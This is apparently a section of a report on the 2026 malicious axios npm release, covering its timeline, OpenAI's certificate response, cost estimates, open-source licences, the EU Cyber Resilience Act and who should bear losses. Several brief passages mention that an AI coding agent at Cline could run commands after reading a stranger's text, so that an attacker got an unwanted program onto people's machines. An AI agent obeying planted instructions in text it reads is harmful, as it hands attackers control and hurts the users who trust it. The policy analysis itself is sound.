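The first malicious version appeared at 00:21 UTC on 31 March and a second at about 01:00, when outsiders were already noticing the attack. npm removed both at 03:15, so more than three quarters of the exposure came after somebody had detected the attack. One reason for the delay is that the attackers also controlled Saayman's GitHub account. Sharma's colleague at StepSecurity posted a warning on the project's page about 20 times, and the attackers deleted it each time. A second maintainer tried to help, but Datadog Security Labs explains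 that he couldn't lock out the hijacked account because it had higher permissions than his. GitHub eventually suspended the account.

Saayman's fellow maintainers worked "around the clock" to restore trust in the package, according to Sharma. Adventures in Nodeland reports that in the same campaign, the attackers had also approached maintainers of Lodash, dotenv, Express and other popular packages. These maintainers lost little, but they now have to treat a friendly message from a stranger as a possible attack.

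Some effects on companies are well established. *axios npm Compromise*, by the security company Huntress, reports that at least 135 of the machines the company monitors contacted the attackers' servers. Trend Micro saw activity consistent with the attack in government, finance, healthcare and several other sectors. *North Korean hackers implicated in major supply chain attack* (2026), from the news site Axios, cites an estimate by Wiz that the axios package is present in about 80 per cent of cloud and code environments, which is the share that could have been hit. But according to Mondoo, another security company, Wiz saw the malware run in only 3 per cent of the environments it monitors.

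Anyone who ran the malicious version had to assume that the attackers had copied every password and key on the machine. Larsen and colleagues told these users to restore the machine to a clean state and replace all of its credentials. They also warned that hundreds of thousands of secrets stolen in this and other recent attacks "could potentially" be circulating, and might lead to extortion and further break-ins.

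OpenAI was one of the companies that downloaded and ran the malicious version of Axios. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), this happened in a workflow that signs the company's Mac apps. The workflow had access to the certificate Macs use to verify that an app comes from OpenAI. Anyone who stole the certificate could have tried to pass off malware as ChatGPT.

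OpenAI thinks the attackers probably didn't get the certificate, because of the order of events in the workflow. It found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data or altered its software. But because theft was still possible, it hired outside investigators, replaced the certificate, rebuilt its Mac apps and told everyone who used them to update by 8 May.

Some of that work fell on users. If a million people each spent two minutes on the update (both numbers are invented), the total would be about 33,000 hours, though many apps update themselves. In *Apple trashed CODEX this morning*, a post on Apple's developer forum, a user complains that OpenAI's coding app was in the bin. An Apple support engineer replied with a link to OpenAI's notice about Axios, but the complaint may concern OpenAI's second certificate change, made in June after the TanStack attack.

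OpenAI says the root cause was how it had configured its own workflow, which used a movable tag and had no minimum age for new packages. The malicious version was online for just under three hours, so a minimum age of four hours would have kept it out.

### What did it cost?

Huntress counted machines and OpenAI listed the steps it took, but none of these accounts gives the total money or hours spent. Axios normally gets about 1.7 million downloads in the length of time that the first malicious version was online, but many of those would have been of older versions. If between 1,000 and 100,000 machines ran the malware, and each took ten hours to check and clean at $100 an hour, the total would be between $1 million and $100 million.

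A compromised package can cost defenders far more than the attackers steal. In September 2025, attackers used developer Josh Junon's account to add malicious code to a group of popular npm packages, and stole less than $1,000 in cryptocurrency. The Stack cites a count of over 2 million downloads of the malicious versions. If one in a thousand of those downloads led to an hour of checking at $100 an hour, defenders spent over $200,000, more than 200 times what the attackers stole.

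The largest gap in the evidence is the share of losses that small users bear. Security companies count infections on machines they monitor, so a five-person business with no monitoring isn't counted, and it may not know that it lost anything. Maintainers' unpaid hours don't appear in anyone's accounts either. To fill these gaps, researchers would need to survey a random sample of affected users, large and small, and ask how long the clean-up took and what they later lost through stolen credentials.

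### Who bears what

The table draws on the Axios accounts and the other cases so far. The last column is largely a judgement, because nobody in these cases has published how they recovered their costs.

| | What they can control | What they pay now | Can they pass it on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainers | Their own computers and accounts, and who else may publish | Unpaid hours, stress, some reputation | No, if they charge nothing |
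| Registries | The rules for publishing, and how fast bad versions disappear | Staff time and scanning | npm's owner can. Donation-funded registries mostly can't |
| Large companies | Which versions they install and when, and which credentials a workflow can reach | Staff, investigators, replacement credentials | Mostly, through prices |
| Small companies without security staff | The same settings, if anyone there knows about them | The same clean-up with fewer people, or a theft they never notice | Partly, if competitors have the same costs |
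| End users | Whether they install updates | Time, broken apps, perhaps stolen data | No |
| AI vendors | What their agents may do by default, and how well they check the reports they send | Their own clean-ups, and grants | Mostly, through prices |

Large companies probably spend the most in total, but the burden on a small company can be much heavier relative to its size. If checking for an infection and replacing credentials took 40 hours at any company, it would use a fifth of the staff's combined hours for one week at a company with five employees, but only 0.02 per cent at one with 5,000.

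An AI vendor can be a victim, as OpenAI was here, with the same losses as any other large software company. It can also supply the agent that lets an attacker in, in which case the loss falls mainly on people like those who downloaded the unwanted program from Cline.

### Licences and lawsuits

Axios is released under the MIT licence, which provides the software "as is", without any warranty, and excludes the authors' liability for damages. Other popular open-source licences have similar terms. A company that spent a weekend dealing with the malicious version therefore has little hope of recovering the cost from Saayman. The attackers are liable in principle, but nobody is likely to collect damages from a group linked to North Korea.

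The disclaimer is a reasonable bargain between a volunteer and a company that chose the package for free. It is less obviously fair to the company's customers, who probably never heard of Axios. They can turn to the company that sold them the product, but its contract usually limits what they can claim. (Some countries' laws override such limits, for example for consumers or deliberate harm.)

### The Cyber Resilience Act

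The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) assigns security duties mainly to companies that sell software and devices. It divides those involved in open-source software into three groups. Manufacturers, which sell a product or make money from it in some other way, have the full set of duties. Stewards are organisations, such as foundations, that give sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use. They have lighter duties, chiefly to keep a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report certain problems. People who only contribute code to someone else's project have no duties under the Act.

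Maintainers control releases, so the exemption for contributors doesn't cover them. What usually protects them is that they give the software away. The European Commission explained this in guidance of July 2026, which Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises. Applied to looseday, the rules work roughly like this:

| Situation | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Ruth and Joakim publish looseday for free | No duties |
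| They add a donations link | No duties, unless the "donation" is really a price |
| Ruth sells a paid edition and keeps the free one | Manufacturer of the paid edition only |
| A foundation supports looseday for commercial users | Steward |
| A company sells a calendar app that contains looseday | Manufacturer of the whole app, with a duty to check looseday |
| PyPI hosts looseday | No duties from hosting alone |
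| A website runs looseday on its own server | Usually outside the Act |

The last row leaves a large gap because the Act covers products that people install, and generally not software that a company runs remotely for its users. A stranger who used looseday to freeze websites would mostly be attacking companies that the Act doesn't require to check the package.

Reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and they also cover products already on sale. A manufacturer that learns of a severe incident, or of a vulnerability that attackers are using, must:

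1. send an early warning within 24 hours;
2. send a fuller notification within 72 hours;
3. send a final report within 14 days of a fix for a vulnerability, or a month after the fuller notification for an incident.

It must also tell affected users. According to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, stewards must report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that they take part in developing the software. They must report severe incidents only if the incidents affect systems they provide for that development.

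The remaining duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to take care that the packages they include don't make their products unsafe, and they will normally have to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years. If they find a flaw in a package, they must tell its maintainer, fix it in their own product and share any fix they write. Fines for manufacturers can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

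EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, marks the Act as changed since publication, but the reporting dates haven't moved. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, updated on 31 July 2026, still gave September, and Orrick gave the 2027 date in September. The original text exempts stewards from the fines in paragraphs 3 to 9 of the article on penalties, but the fine for failing to report is in paragraph 2. Fermigier (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, reads the exemption as complete. Lawmakers almost certainly intended that, but a steward in a dispute should check the current text.

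If the Axios attack happened today, Saayman would probably not have to report it, as long as nobody made money from the package in a way that counts as selling it. OpenAI probably would, because the definition of a severe incident includes one that is "capable of leading to" malicious code in a product, and a thief with the signing certificate might have managed that. OpenAI published its notice ten days after the malicious version ran. Under the new rules, it would have had to report the incident within 24 hours of learning about it.

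These reports could eventually supply some of the missing loss data, but they must describe an incident's severity and impact and need not state its cost in money. They will also not cover most websites or any unpaid maintainers.

A separate EU directive on defective products covers compensation and makes manufacturers liable even if they weren't at fault. It applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. A missing security update can count as a defect. Free software supplied outside a business is exempt, but a manufacturer that builds it into a product can be liable for defects in that software. The directive compensates people for injury and for damage to private property or data, so it wouldn't cover the time a company loses to a compromise.

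The Act applies according to where a product is sold, so an American company that sells an app in Europe has the same duties as a European one. The United States has no general equivalent, so who bears the loss there depends more on contracts and the licence.

### Should the cheapest preventer pay?

Many lawyers and economists, following the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, argue that liability for an accident should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. That person then has a reason to take the precaution, which keeps the combined cost of accidents and prevention as low as possible.

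Applied literally to packages, the principle would often place the loss on the volunteer maintainer. Suppose an attack like the one on Axios hits a popular package once in ten years and costs everyone combined $10 million, or $1 million a year on average. If the maintainer published only from a separate computer, at a cost of $1,500 a year in equipment and inconvenience, the risk might fall by half, saving an average of $500,000 a year. Nobody else could achieve that saving as cheaply.

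But the other half of the risk would remain, so a liable volunteer who took every reasonable precaution would still face an expected $500,000 a year in claims for software that earns nothing. A sensible volunteer would stop publishing, leaving users with a package that nobody fixes. It would be much better for someone else to be liable and pay the volunteer the $1,500.

The registry is a stronger candidate to bear the loss, because one change to its rules can protect every package. Before the malicious release, the attackers changed the email address on Saayman's npm account. npm could have held new versions for a day after any email change, which would inconvenience very few people. Adventures in Nodeland suggests checking for unfamiliar devices, new sessions and odd time zones, as fraud departments do. Attackers would adapt to each rule, but they would have to work harder.

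Unlimited liability would be a poor fit for registries. npm's owner could survive a $10 million claim, but a registry funded by donations might have to close. It makes more sense to require registries to take specific precautions, with funding from the companies that download the most packages.

For **the hosting platform**, the Axios attack suggests that an emergency freeze would be a cheap improvement. GitHub could let any maintainer freeze a project, and npm could stop its releases and hide the newest version at the same time. The second maintainer was working on the problem by 01:38, and a freeze then would have prevented over half of the exposure. But an attacker with a hijacked account could use the freeze to block a security fix, so the platform would need staff who can lift it quickly. The platform could also make the default workflow settings safer.

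The commercial user can prevent its own loss most easily. OpenAI needed only one setting to do so. Companies that can afford security staff already bear most of their own clean-up costs, so they hardly need another penalty to take those costs seriously. They do need a reason to care about their customers' losses, which the European rules provide. A small company that has never heard of cooldowns won't respond to liability for not using one, so a safe default would help it more.

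No one has shown that **the supplier of an agent** contributed to the Axios attack. At Cline, however, the agent could run commands after reading a stranger's text. A supplier that disables this combination by default protects thousands of projects at once. But suppliers can't see which credentials maintainers leave within an agent's reach, so making them pay for every loss would be unfair. Liability for all misuse would probably also lead them to remove useful abilities such as reproducing bugs. It would be fairer to hold suppliers liable for unsafe defaults and commercial users liable for turning off protections.

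### Demands without money

The main objection to new duties is that they may drive volunteers away even if the law exempts them. Muncaster (2026), in *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act*, reports a warning from OpenSSF that 66 per cent of open-source practitioners were unready for the Act's deadline and unaware of it. Some will give up a project over duties they don't have, and others may found an association to handle donations and then discover that it counts as a steward under the Act. The first duties look bearable. A guest on *CRA vulnerability reporting with Daniel Thompson* (Bressers, 2026) describes them as not too bad, but says there are plenty more to come.

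Companies may also pass their new duties on to maintainers without paying for the work. The Act lets a manufacturer check a package by reviewing its update history, searching vulnerability databases or running its own tests, but sending Ruth a questionnaire may be easier. If 200 companies each send one that takes half an hour, she needs 100 hours to answer them all. She has no legal duty to reply, but a conscientious maintainer might feel bad about ignoring them, and a company could threaten to drop the package.

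From December 2027, the law will require some duplicate reports. If 200 manufacturers find the same flaw in looseday with the same AI tool, each has to report it to Ruth. The manufacturers' duty to share fixes should help her if the fixes are good and they don't each send a different one.

One remedy is to check a package once for everybody. The Act allows the Commission to set up voluntary security attestations, which manufacturers, users or public bodies could pay for. Ruth would then answer one set of questions, perhaps for a fee. Fermigier wrote in September that no such scheme existed yet, and that it was still undecided who pays maintainers.

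The European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* mentions an "Open Source Maintenance Instrument" for packages on a list of critical dependencies. The Commission plans to measure the share of listed packages that receive active support. Looseday would qualify only if it were listed, and a package with two volunteers and no one lobbying for it could easily be left off.
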